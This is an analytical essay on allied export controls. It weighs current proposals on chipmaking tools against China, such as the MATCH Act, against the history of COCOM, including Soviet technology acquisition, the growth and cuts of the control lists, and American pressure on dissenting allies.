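Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein agree with Marks that the allies need a new body, but they worked out its membership and powers in more detail. Wolf ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, and Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wrote *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022) three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the allies had just agreed on sweeping controls against Moscow.

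They start with the limits of the existing bodies. Four international regimes coordinate export controls, one each for missile technology, nuclear goods, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms with related dual-use goods (the Wassenaar Arrangement). All four decide by consensus, so Russia, a member of three, can't be expelled without its own agreement. The regimes' mandates cover weapons and the goods needed to make them, so they have no authority to respond to China's drive for dominance in key technologies, its use of civilian technology for military ends, or the sale of surveillance equipment to repressive governments. Most allied governments also lacked the legal power to restrict unlisted goods to a particular country.

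Wolf and Weinstein accepted that America could fill the gap alone for a while, but they thought unilateral controls eventually become ineffective and hurt the country that imposes them. The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown that allied governments would change their laws when they shared a purpose, and they wanted to build on that before the urgency faded. They proposed a new regime of "techno-democracies" that would decide together which goods, buyers and uses to control.

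They warn that attempting everything at once would probably fail, so they set out a sequence. The willing governments would first sign a document recording the controls they had already adopted on Russia. They would then write a charter and quickly agree on one new measure, most likely a common rule against supplying military users in countries under arms embargoes. Every member would have to give its officials the legal power to control exports by country, buyer and use, and spend more on enforcement. In return, members would face fewer barriers to trade with each other, and most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports.

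That last incentive closely resembles McGuire's, and McGuire, like Wolf and Weinstein, cites the Russia coalition as evidence that it works. Under McGuire's plan, allies earn an exemption by matching American rules, whereas under Wolf and Weinstein's they earn it by joining a body that writes the rules jointly. A government in that body could argue against a proposed control before it took effect. But Wolf and Weinstein do not say how members would vote, and requiring unanimity could recreate the paralysis they complain of. Despite their paper's title, they list COCOM's lessons, including what to avoid, among the questions that others still need to study, rather than treating it as a blueprint.

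Lind and Mastanduno criticize this proposal in particular. They argue that a formal regime aimed at China would force governments to take sides publicly, and that some, perhaps South Korea, might decline to join. Washington would then be tempted to sanction its allies' firms. They also fear that aims such as human rights and supply-chain security would pull the regime away from the narrow military purpose on which governments can most easily agree. Wolf and Weinstein, however, consider those aims a main reason to create a new regime.

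European governments prioritize consent but have not proposed a new body. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, 2026, Xinhua reported. Sefcovic said Europe's controls already work and offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". The Dutch government prefers to license exports case by case and thinks export controls work best through voluntary cooperation, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

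The Dutch also insist that export decisions belong to national governments. COCOM's members could not claim this as strongly, because they had accepted one another's vetoes.

Supporters of the MATCH Act can reply that it also begins with diplomacy. Under the June text published by the House Rules Committee (2026), officials would have to identify the chokepoint tools "in consultation with" partners and allies. But the bill's fallback would apply even to an ally that still disagreed after being consulted.

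Another argument against the bill comes from people who don't object to pressing allies hard. ChinaTalk describes the MATCH Act as Congress's first major attempt to write export controls into law, a job that usually belongs to the executive branch. The pro-Trump newsletter writer who publishes as Amuse on X makes the fullest case for leaving that job to the executive. Amuse wrote the piece shortly before the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, where the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump.

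The writer concedes that the sponsors have found a real problem. House investigators reported that five leading toolmakers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. But the president already has the power to tighten controls, deny licenses and press allies. Existing law directs him to seek allied controls consistent with American ones "to the extent possible". The bill would replace that phrase with a deadline and a test of equivalence, which would settle in advance which allied offers he could accept.

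To show the drawback, the writer imagines an offer from Jetten. The Dutch would immediately stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced Chinese fabs, share intelligence on users and let Americans verify the result. In exchange, they would keep case-by-case licensing for a set of older factories. A president might reasonably prefer this offer to a wider ban that takes longer to hurt China, but the offer could fail the equivalence test. Defenders of the deadline say it strengthens the president's hand because the Dutch will know he has to act. The writer answers that it "strengthens one threat and weakens every offer that depends on his discretion". If no deal short of equivalence can succeed, the Dutch have more to gain from lobbying Congress and waiting to see whether anyone enforces the law.

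The piece also cites deals that Washington's freedom to negotiate has made possible. During Trump's first term, Washington lacked the legal power to stop ASML from shipping an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, the export license lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. In 2025 Trump suspended for a year a rule extending controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended new restrictions on rare earths in return. The embargo of the Soviet bloc also allowed such bargains, as when Heath and Nixon settled the Serpukhov sale between themselves.

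The newsletter does not address a drawback that allies see in presidential discretion. In the *Texas National Security Review* interview, Mastanduno described their anger in 2025, when Washington asked them to restrict sales and then loosened its own controls on software and AI chips in exchange for minerals and soybean purchases. A president with the discretion to negotiate a better deal with the Dutch could also use it to make a deal with Beijing at allies' expense. Allies that want their consent respected therefore have reason to distrust that discretion as well as a congressional deadline.

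### The facts in dispute

COCOM's records cannot settle who ought to decide what a Dutch company may sell. But each position also depends on claims of fact:

- Did denying technology work? Marks, Galeev and Sastry need the embargo to have held the Soviet Union back. Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet economy did most of that to itself. McGuire depends on the history least, since his case rests on how hard the machines are to copy.
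- Do control lists stay short? If growth is as hard to resist as Lind and Mastanduno believe, a narrow list like the one Marks proposes would not stay narrow. McGuire wants a long list from the start, so for him growth matters only if it drives allies away.
- Can Washington hold its allies, and by what means? The MATCH Act's sponsors expect them to adopt equivalent controls once refusing no longer wins their firms any sales. Wolf and Weinstein expect lasting cooperation only from governments that helped to write the rules.
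- Which kind of rule is easier to enforce? McGuire favors a country-wide control on this ground too. Lind and Mastanduno expect any rule to become harder to enforce as its list lengthens.
- Does China's position in the market change the answer? For Marks it rules out a broad embargo, and for Lind and Mastanduno it gives Beijing the means to retaliate. McGuire sees dependence in the same trade figures, because China spent $385 billion on imported chips in 2024, more than it spent on oil.

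## Whether the embargo slowed Soviet technology

Whether denial worked is disputed even for the Soviet Union. In 1981 the economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay Soviet progress. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno treat his study as authoritative and claim no more than he did. Chips are the best test of his judgment, because American intelligence agencies followed them closely and they are the subject of today's controls. There is good evidence that Soviet chipmakers stayed years behind the West even after acquiring thousands of Western machines, but the evidence on how much of that lag the embargo caused is poor.

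### How far behind Soviet chipmakers were

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that the United States led in electronics by about two to five years, and he said controls had contributed to that lead. In Lind and Mastanduno's account, he gave no figure for how much.

A more alarming CIA account, published in April 1982, found that Soviet and Eastern European spies had acquired so much American technology that they threatened national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). Lind and Mastanduno add that the CIA blamed weak enforcement of COCOM's rules for letting the Soviets put integrated circuits into weapons sooner than expected.

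The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (September 1985) gave the best-known estimate, that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. It attributed this largely to chipmaking equipment that Moscow had bought or smuggled. The Pentagon did not name the organization that had prepared the paper. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, broadly hinted that it was his own agency when he told the recipient of one copy that the graphics and style might look familiar (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). Later writers cite the paper both as a CIA report and as a Pentagon estimate, but these are the same document and not independent evidence.

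Several other estimates date from the last decade of the Cold War. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* contains a 1983 assessment of the technology available for future Soviet weapons. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* gives the general view of Western experts on computing and communications. Two panels of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also reviewed the intelligence and published their findings in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) and *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

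| Source | Field | Estimated Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | electronics | 2–5 years |
| CIA, 1983 | technology for future weapons | about 5 years, but up to 15 in some areas of computing |
| U.S. Department of Defense, 1985 | microelectronics | 4–6 years, down from 10–12 |
| CIA, 1980s | information technology | 5–10 years or more |
| National Academies, 1987 | most dual-use technology | 5–10 years, and not closing |
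| National Academies, 1991 | most key technologies | at least 5–10 years |

Mountain's figure of two to five years in 1978 is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 10–12 years for only a few years earlier. Part of the difference may come from what each estimate measured, since a country's lag can differ between its laboratories, its mass production and the chips in its weapons. Another text in the CIA's released files put Soviet microelectronics about five years behind the United States and Japan but described the gap in military uses as smaller. The 1987 panel likewise found that Soviet weapons in the field were often as modern as Western ones, because Moscow put so much effort into developing and producing military hardware.

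A lag in computers also mattered less to Soviet weapons designers than it would have to American ones. Soviet designers had tended to avoid complex, multipurpose weapons that depend on computers, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*. The agency expected that tendency to change as the Soviets tried to stay competitive. It did not expect them to have a supercomputer before 1985, although an American company had delivered the first commercial one in 1976.

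The trend is disputed too. The Pentagon's own experts compared the two countries each year in 20 militarily important technologies. In November 1985, CNN Money (1985) reported that the Soviets were catching up in six of them, but that these gains were less important than microelectronics, computers and software. The 1986 comparison listed chipmaking among the 13 fields the United States led and did not mark the balance there as shifting. By 1990 the United States led in 15 fields. The Soviets may have made up ground in the 1970s by equipping their factories with Western tools, then stopped gaining as chips became harder to copy. The estimates don't prove this, but it would fit both the shrinking gap in the Pentagon's estimates and the panels' finding that the lead held.

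### How Moscow got the machines

Much of the evidence on Soviet methods comes from Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell. From the spring of 1981, Vetrov handed over some 4,000 pages and identified 250 KGB officers who collected technology in the West, according to Oleson (2024). The Pentagon's 1985 paper drew heavily on these documents. Vetrov had worked in Directorate T, the KGB's technology branch. The CIA's *The Farewell Dossier* dates the branch to 1970 and describes it as the leadership's response to a lag of more than a decade. Lind and Mastanduno date it to 1963.

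They described two programs. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons production, ran one of them to obtain blueprints and single samples for engineers to study. Designers in twelve industries submitted requests, and the commission assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, Eastern European spy services and civilian bodies such as the Academy of Sciences. In the late 1970s it set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, roughly $1.4 billion at the time. In one case the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. Copying its design saved Soviet engineers several hundred man-years of work.

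The program that helped Soviet chip factories most was run jointly by the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services, and it bought production equipment in bulk. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, in a single year of the early 1970s they illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon that manufacturers slice into wafers; 99 diffusion furnaces, which change the silicon's electrical properties; 10 mask aligners, which position the circuit pattern over the wafer; and three testers. The next year's acquisitions were similar. Over about a decade the Soviets obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment, covering every stage from preparing materials to final testing. That total includes machines whose export no Western government controlled, so it overstates how much got past COCOM.

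Moscow also bought finished chips, perhaps as many as 100 million a year, through trading companies in third countries. COCOM did not control silicon until 1980, and before then Moscow legally bought hundreds of tons of it.

Most of the people who moved the equipment were hired traders. They set up shell companies to place orders, falsified the description of the goods or the name of the buyer, and shipped through several countries. American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part. The best-known trader was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 companies in Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 his companies bought seven powerful VAX computers, which the Soviets wanted for designing chips. Swedish and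 West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it reached the Soviet Union.

Traders such as Mueller worked for a fee or commission and arranged the purchase, storage and delivery themselves, so Soviet officials ran little risk. Some also installed, tested and serviced the machines, so buyers could get some technical help, though not from the manufacturer's own engineers.

Accounts differ on how far Western manufacturers cooperated. The Pentagon concluded that makers of production equipment had rarely taken part knowingly and had often been victims. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications*, a secret paper from February 1982, was harsher, stating that some American and foreign firms were willing to break the rules for profit and that individuals inside supplier companies sometimes knew where a machine was going. Lind and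 Mastanduno report that firms based in the United States and West Germany helped the Soviets build their most advanced chip factory. Galeev and Sastry note that the Bruchhausen semiconductor smuggling of 1977 to 1980 drew little response from Washington.

The Soviets used this equipment to build an industry that they would otherwise have had to develop on their own. The CIA described the science center at Zelenograd, the nearest Soviet equivalent to Silicon Valley, as equipped "literally from scratch" with Western technology. COCOM therefore failed to keep chipmaking tools out of the Soviet Union, though it may have delayed their arrival and made them scarcer and more expensive.

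According to the Military Industrial Commission's own reports, the Soviets fully or partly satisfied only about a third of their requests for Western technology in a given year. The Pentagon took this as a sign that Western controls and counterintelligence were having an effect. That inference is weak, because ministries may have asked for more than they expected to get, and the number of requests was growing by about 15% a year.

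These losses count against COCOM only if export controls could have prevented them. The 1987 National Academies panel concluded that espionage, meaning the theft of classified information, had done the most damage, and that export controls cannot prevent it. A stolen radar design is therefore not evidence that the embargo failed, but smuggled furnaces, which were central to the chip industry, are evidence of failure, at least where COCOM controlled them.

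### Why the machines did not close the gap

The rival explanation, which Lind and Mastanduno think is perhaps the most important, is that the Soviet economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. In a 1985 paper, the Pentagon gave this view considerable support, blaming Soviet dependence on the West mainly on poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation.

Waste began before machines reached factories, as Soviet agencies bid against one another for the same goods, according to Soviet archives that Galeev and Sastry cite. A truck plant, military factories, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer. Ministries also asked several intelligence services for identical machines.

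Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas. Installing an unfamiliar process would disrupt output in the short run, and Hanson observed that managers had no prospect of rewards like the large ones a Western firm might earn by taking that risk. Lind and Mastanduno add that factories in different industries had few direct links. A chip plant that needed purer chemicals or a new part could not simply find a willing supplier and had to rely on planners to arrange one.

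Hanson's best evidence comes from the chemical industry, where Soviet plants legally bought Western equipment and had the sellers' help in running it. Imports led to more imports instead of self-sufficiency. Managers at one plant made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Ending COCOM's controls might not have made Soviet chipmakers self-sufficient either. But chemical plants change much more slowly than chip factories, and the comparison can't show how quickly Soviet chipmakers would have progressed with open access.

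Copying Western chips added a further delay. Soviet engineers reproduced Intel's 8080A processor as the KR580IK80A. They also copied a family of Texas Instruments chips and used it in missiles and other weapons from the mid-1970s. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that this strategy condemned the Soviet Union to backwardness. By the time its engineers had reproduced a Western chip and equipped a plant to make it, Western firms had moved on to newer designs.

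Copying also got harder as chips became denser. To copy an advanced chip, engineers had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together, and master each processing step. The U.S. Department of Defense warned that the time this took could widen the microelectronics gap again. The 1987 panel reached a similar view from the experience of American firms, which needed great care and considerable time to reproduce a product at their own foreign subsidiaries, even with the right equipment and every detail of the process. A Soviet factory with smuggled machines and a sample chip was in a far worse position. The panel thought Soviet reliance on foreign technology might have widened the lag, since much of what arrived was already out of date.

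The Soviets could nevertheless use some Western technology well. By their own estimate, documents on the American F-18 fighter saved their aviation and radar industries about five years in developing a new fire-control radar. Fighter radar had priority for the country's best engineers and materials. The 1987 panel thought that, for most products, a few units reaching the Soviets had little military significance. But it thought a few precision machines could matter greatly if each helped to produce many other things, as with the ball-bearing grinders that the Soviets had bought legally. The 1991 panel thought that the milling machines Toshiba sold for making submarine propellers might have removed a bottleneck in Soviet military industry.

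The Soviet chip industry could run Western machines, though slowly and wastefully, and could not easily replace them. The embargo would have had no effect if Soviet factories had been unable to use any Western equipment, and little effect if they could quickly have built their own. The industry's internal weaknesses may therefore have made the embargo more effective, and the embargo in turn pushed Soviet engineers toward copying. If each cause made the other worse, the lag cannot be divided neatly into a Soviet share and a COCOM share.

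### Who made the estimates

COCOM began work in 1950, years before engineers built the first integrated circuit, so there is no embargo-free period of Soviet chipmaking to compare. The gap between Soviet and Western chips narrowed in the 1970s, but that does not prove the embargo failed, because the gap might have narrowed faster without it.

The people who made the estimates also had reasons to prefer particular answers. Mountain was judging a policy he had run. The CIA and the Pentagon wanted tighter controls and more counterintelligence, so they had reason to stress how much the Soviets were getting. Presenting the 1985 paper, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the West was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union", the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. He also said that Western technology advanced 5,000 Soviet research projects a year, shortening or eliminating a stage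 of research in 27% of them and raising the "technical level" in 66%. A higher technical level could mean anything from a minor improvement to a new generation of weapon, so the total is a poor measure of how much time the Soviets gained.

Vetrov's documents are better evidence than an outside estimate because Soviet officials wrote them for one another. But those officials had reason to exaggerate, because an agency that reported large savings from stolen blueprints was also defending its budget. The 1987 panel advised caution for this reason. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers inflated savings but thought the commission's totals were, if anything, too low, because they probably left out capital costs.

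The Defense Department also paid for a study, published in 1985, of how much the Soviets had saved on research and how much the West would have to spend in response. The 1987 panel and the experts it consulted found the method and conclusions unconvincing. The panels were more independent, but they too relied on the intelligence agencies for most of their facts. In 1991 the second National Academies panel reported that the agencies still found it hard to determine what Western technology had contributed to Soviet weapons, and that no new public source had matched Vetrov's papers. It also criticized analysts for assuming that Soviet designers needed whatever Western designers would have needed.

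### What evidence could separate the causes

Recent work has not settled whether the embargo slowed Soviet technology. Galeev and Sastry do not estimate how many years it set the Soviets back, and Lind and Mastanduno still rely on Hanson's 1981 book and Mountain's 1978 article for its effect on the technology gap.

Factory records would be more useful than another overall estimate. For each Western machine at a plant such as Zelenograd, a historian would want to know when managers ordered it, when it arrived, when it began regular production, and what share of its chips worked. A furnace that arrived three years late through a front company, or stopped because nobody could obtain a spare part, would be evidence that the embargo had worked, while one that sat in its crate for two years would be evidence of bad management.

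Changes in the control lists offer another test. Silicon is a promising case because the Soviets bought it openly until the West restricted it in 1980, and afterward had to get it through smugglers. If Soviet chip output or quality fell soon after 1980, and fell most in plants that used imported silicon, the restriction would be the likely cause. Historians would have to allow for other controls that the United States tightened at about the same time, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and check for stockpiles that could have hidden the effect for a year or two.

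Comparisons between countries are weaker but could still help. From 1952 to 1957 COCOM's members embargoed more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, so two planned economies faced different restrictions at the same time. But the two countries were at such different stages of industrial development that historians could attribute little of the difference between them to the embargo. The years after the embargo do not provide a clean test either. COCOM freed most personal computers from control in 1990, but the Soviet state collapsed the following year, and its chip factories lost their main customer and their planners before anyone could see how they would have performed under open trade.

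## Whether the embargo lists stayed short

In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted that COCOM keep restricting personal computers, although shops all over the world sold them. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno treat such cases as typical, saying that officials set out to control a few military technologies and the list then grows. COCOM's record only partly supports this. Its list more than tripled in a little over two years, but members later cut it by about a third in each of 1954, 1958 and 1990, and by half in 1991.

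### From 86 items to 149

Members kept the list secret, so the early counts are outsiders' estimates. The researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre compiled the longest series from sources that included members' national lists and private interviews. OTA reprinted the series in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*.

| Date | Items under embargo | Change from the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | first count |
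| November 1951 | 270 | up 184 |
| January 1952 | 285 | up 15 |
| March 1954 | 265 | down 20 |
| August 1954 | 170 | down 95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | up 11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | down 63 |
| August 1965 | 161 | up 43 |
| September 1969 | 156 | down 5 |
| September 1972 | 151 | down 5 |
| March 1976 | 149 | down 2 |

The embargo lists grew steeply with the Korean War. American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy", and they pressed the other members to embargo much more than military technology. After the fighting stopped, the Europeans pressed just as hard for trade, and in 1954 members removed 95 items from the lists within five months.

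They argued for another five months before the cut of 1958. According to Time's *Trade*, the goods they freed included civil aircraft, trucks of all kinds, oil refinery equipment, turbines, diesel engines and slower tankers. Most of these are ordinary heavy industrial goods, which shows how far the wartime embargo had extended beyond weapons.

The count then rose by more than a third between 1958 and 1965, and OTA gives no reason. Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless describe the embargo of the 1960s as narrow and say it worked reasonably well. It could have been narrow even as the list grew, because the number of entries is a poor measure of how much an embargo covers. One entry for trucks affects far more trade than ten entries for ten kinds of laser.

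The number of items on the list hardly changed after 1965. The Carter administration told Congress in 1978 that list reviews now deleted a few items, added a few, and mostly rewrote technical descriptions to keep up with progress. But members were relaxing the embargo, mostly by approving exceptions. The value of these exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and inflation accounts for little of the increase. Computers' share of that value rose from 23% in 1971 to 63% in 1977. The allies even approved sales of major car and semiconductor factories to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the 1987 panel's report.

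However, the same chapter reports that civilian industry was overtaking the military in many advanced fields, and that sophisticated dual-use goods were becoming a larger part of world trade. The controls therefore applied to a growing share of commercial exports, even when members added nothing to the lists. A limit on the speed of exported computers that affected a few laboratory machines in one decade could affect ordinary office machines in the next, unless members kept raising it.

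### The Bucy Report

J. Fred Bucy's Pentagon panel wanted a much shorter list. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), drew on four groups of specialists in airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the semiconductor group.

The groups ranked 17 ways in which technology passes from one country to another. In all four industries, complete factories, licenses with extensive teaching, and joint ventures came at the top, while trade exhibits and sales of finished products came near the bottom. The panel reasoned that buyers seldom learn current manufacturing methods by taking a finished product apart. It recommended lifting controls on most products without direct military significance, so that officials would have time to study the few transactions that transferred design and manufacturing know-how.

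Production machines fell between the two extremes. The panel thought a machine sold without instruction conveyed only part of a process, but it could matter greatly to a country that already had engineers and most of a production line, because it might be the one thing missing. The panel called such equipment "keystone" when it was unique and the rest of the line consisted of general-purpose machines.

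The Bucy panel also rejected end-use promises for production equipment. It argued that if a machine could make strategic products, no statement by the buyer would prevent military use, so officials should judge the machine by what it enabled its owner to do. The case for a country-wide ban on chipmaking tools rests on much the same reasoning, although the panel also called for fewer controls overall.

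Controls on production affect civilian industry more widely than controls on finished goods because one process serves many products. Officials can embargo a missile guidance chip without affecting washing machines, but an embargo on the etching machine that makes the chip also affects factories that make chips for washing machines. The owner of such a factory can switch from one kind of chip to the other. Lind and Mastanduno add that controls on products had made it easier to separate civilian buyers from military ones.

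Know-how is even harder to confine. The panel observed that Soviet engineers who ran large Western computers for purely commercial purposes would gain experience they could later use in military work. Lind and Mastanduno read this as an argument for controlling such computers, but the panel made the narrower point that inspections and other safeguards could not stop people from learning.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

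Congress wrote the panel's categories of critical exports into the Export Administration Act of 1979 almost word for word, and the Pentagon began listing the technologies that fit them. Fogleman and Viator (1990), in *The Critical Technologies Approach*, described the list as a compendium of American science and technology. The classified version had more than 700 pages, plus another 10,000 pages of supporting documents, and the public version had 243 pages. David Wilson, who helped lead a group of university and Pentagon representatives on export controls, told Congress that the list seemed to be a catalog of every technology in the country. The list reportedly included cigar-making machines and mattress fillers.

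The list grew because it covered manufacturing techniques, and almost any advanced technique has some military use. A list of weapons parts would have been limited by the number of weapons. Controls on know-how also applied to people who shipped nothing. Under American rules, a scientist who explained restricted technical data to a foreign colleague was exporting it, even inside the United States, though Bucy had often said that science itself should stay free of controls.

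The approach also had a commercial motive. Fogleman and Viator suggest that Bucy saw the country's interests and those of his company, Texas Instruments, as the same. He had warned Congress that American firms were creating their own competitors by selling know-how to state-owned companies.

The list, however, was an American guide for officials deciding what to control, not a COCOM list, and Washington had to persuade its allies before any of it could bind them. It began as a way to narrow controls, but it grew and eventually became useless as a guide even in the United States. Officials from the Pentagon and the Commerce and State departments told Congress's auditors that it was out of date and too broad to guide export controls, and they did not use it for export decisions, according to the GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013).

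### After the invasion of Afghanistan

Western equipment helped build the Kama River truck plant, and some of the plant's trucks carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan in 1979. American politicians were outraged, although officials had considered the equipment nonstrategic. COCOM members had lifted the embargo on trucks two decades earlier, but the factory kept making them after relations worsened, as one would expect from the Bucy panel's reasoning.

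Members then tightened the embargo mostly by changing how they applied the list. COCOM stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union but still allowed them for Eastern Europe. The United States urged its partners to restrict personal computers more tightly, including models in common commercial use. Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan had been asking for a much shorter list for years.

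No published count covers the years between 1976 and 1990. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, put the industrial list at 116 categories in early 1990, compared with 149 items in 1976. The two figures may not count the same things, but they are not evidence that the number of entries grew in the decade when American pressure was strongest.

The controls still covered a lot of trade. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another chapter by the 1987 panel, estimated that as much as half of U.S. exports of nonmilitary manufactured goods in 1985 needed some form of government-approved license. Nine out of ten applications were for sales to non-Communist countries, which needed licenses because officials feared that buyers there would resell the goods to the Soviet bloc. An American customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing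 after PCs." Two-thirds of the applications in the panel's sample were for goods so ordinary that any COCOM member could sell them to China without asking the committee.

The Pentagon's own attempt to measure the benefits of controls pointed toward a shorter list. Its experts found important military technology in 79 of about 2,000 license applications, most of them rejected. The panel concluded that most of the benefits probably came from a narrow range of goods.

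### The cuts of 1990 and 1991

By the spring of 1990 the Berlin Wall had fallen and the Warsaw Pact was breaking up. The White House (1990) proposed dropping 30 of the 120 categories it counted on COCOM's list and narrowing 13 more. It promised "higher fences around fewer goods". Jake Sullivan made a similar promise of a small yard and a high fence three decades later.

In June 1990 COCOM agreed to drop 38 categories from its embargo list. *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R* (McLaughlin, 1990), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that 30 came off on July 1, including vacuum pumps and metal rolling mills, and that eight more were due to follow in August. By May 1991 the industrial list had 80 items, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). Members then replaced it with a "core list" of ten broad categories. The White House (1991)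 said this reduced controls by 50%, on top of a 33% reduction the year before. That is well short of the nearly 90% cut suggested by the drop from 80 items to ten categories.

The White House justified the cuts by saying that the strategic situation had changed and that some technologies had spread so widely that controls on them were obsolete. Companies such as IBM and AT&T were lobbying for cuts, and West Germany pushed for them harder than any other government. Some members of its parliament had proposed abolishing COCOM.

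For the core list, members adopted a British proposal to start from scratch and include only what they agreed was essential, so a single government could no longer keep an old item by vetoing its removal. In June 1990, the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill that would have applied the same principle to American controls by striking every item from the list and requiring officials to justify each one they wanted back. Until then, according to McLaughlin, the burden of proof had fallen on whoever wanted an item removed.

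Cutting the list created a risk outside the Cold War. Iraq was trying to buy American furnaces that could help a nuclear weapons program, and the July 1990 cuts freed that type of furnace from control. According to Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*, luck stopped the shipment, which customs officers had held up in June. In the 1991 agreement, members promised to keep controlling, under their own laws, any freed goods that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

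COCOM's controls expanded because of war and a worsening view of Moscow. They contracted when the threat receded, when allies pushed hard enough for trade, and when goods became so common that denying them was pointless. Embargo lists therefore do not always grow. The warning that controls spread is closer to the truth for controls on manufacturing, which affect more of the civilian economy as the technology becomes common, even if the list stays the same length.

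### Chipmaking tools since 2022

The American tool controls grew quickly at first. BIS began with a short country-wide list in 2022, lengthened it a year later, and added 24 more types of equipment and some software in December 2024. No war prompted this growth. Lind and Mastanduno trace the later additions to Chinese firms' efforts to get around the earlier rules by buying through third countries and making advanced chips with equipment that BIS had not controlled.

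Multi-patterning weakens the Bucy panel's keystone test, which would otherwise seem to limit the list because few machines in a fab are unique. Once a fab can print fine features with an older scanner, that scanner becomes the keystone, and the case for controlling it is as good as the case for controlling the newer one was.

The controls stopped growing after December 2024. Lind and Mastanduno had expected them to keep growing under President Trump, and in 2025 his administration did restrict chip-design software, but it lifted that control by August, reportedly as part of its minerals deal with Beijing. Beijing's power to retaliate fits this pause better than any of the causes of COCOM's cuts. American officials had not decided that China was less of a threat, and advanced tools had not become widely available.

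The House narrowed the MATCH Act in committee, but if the bill passes, it will still expand the existing controls, especially on DUV immersion machines.

The House text would expire after five years, but the history of American export controls gives little reason to rely on an expiry date to prevent permanent growth. Congress first gave the president peacetime authority over such exports in 1940, for two years. It extended that authority four times by 1947, replaced it in 1949 with a law due to expire in 1953, and kept extending that law for two decades. The 1987 panel found that in all that time nobody had completely overhauled the list of controlled goods. An expiry date requires Congress to vote again, but it does not require anyone to justify each item, as COCOM's members had to do in 1991.

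## How the United States dealt with dissenting allies, then and now

Under COCOM's unanimity rule, Washington could not tighten the embargo without the consent of every other member. When allies disagreed, American governments threatened to cut their aid, negotiated a separate and stricter list for China, tolerated a growing number of exceptions and, in 1982, imposed sanctions on European companies. The allies restricted trade most when they shared Washington's fear of the embargoed country, and none of these methods kept them cooperating for long after that fear faded.

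### The Battle Act

In 1951 Western European governments still relied on American aid, and many members of Congress resented aiding governments whose firms sold to the Soviet bloc during the Korean War. That year's Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle, tied the aid to the embargo. If a country knowingly allowed arms or atomic materials to reach the bloc, the president had to end all its aid. For other strategic goods, such as oil and transport equipment, he could let the aid continue if he found that stopping it would harm American security.

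Presidents made that finding whenever a case came up, and no country ever lost its aid under the act. In 1952, for example, Denmark delivered a tanker that it had promised to the Soviet Union in an earlier trade agreement, and President Truman continued its aid. The Europeans knew that a cutoff would weaken the armies the aid was supposed to strengthen.

A threat can work without being carried out, so this record doesn't prove that the Battle Act failed. But the timing suggests that it added little. COCOM's embargo list had nearly finished its wartime growth by November 1951, a month after Truman signed the act, although Congress had attached cruder conditions to aid earlier that year. The war had worried the Europeans more than pressure from Congress had.

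### The China differential

American officials at first advised against treating China more harshly than the Soviet Union. According to Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, National Security Council staff wrote in 1949 that severe restrictions would probably not win allied support, would push China toward Moscow and would leave Japan more dependent on the United States. They considered British support "essential" to any controls. Britain, with Hong Kong and large investments in China to protect, was willing to restrict only goods of high military value, and only if France, the Netherlands, Belgium, the Philippines and Japan did the same.

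The Korean War changed the American position more than the British one. Washington imposed a complete embargo on China in December 1950, and in January 1952 COCOM's members agreed to restrict more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential. The United States also wanted a separate organization for the Far East, but Canada, France and Britain opposed it. They compromised in the late summer of 1952 on a China Committee (CHINCOM) that operated under COCOM.

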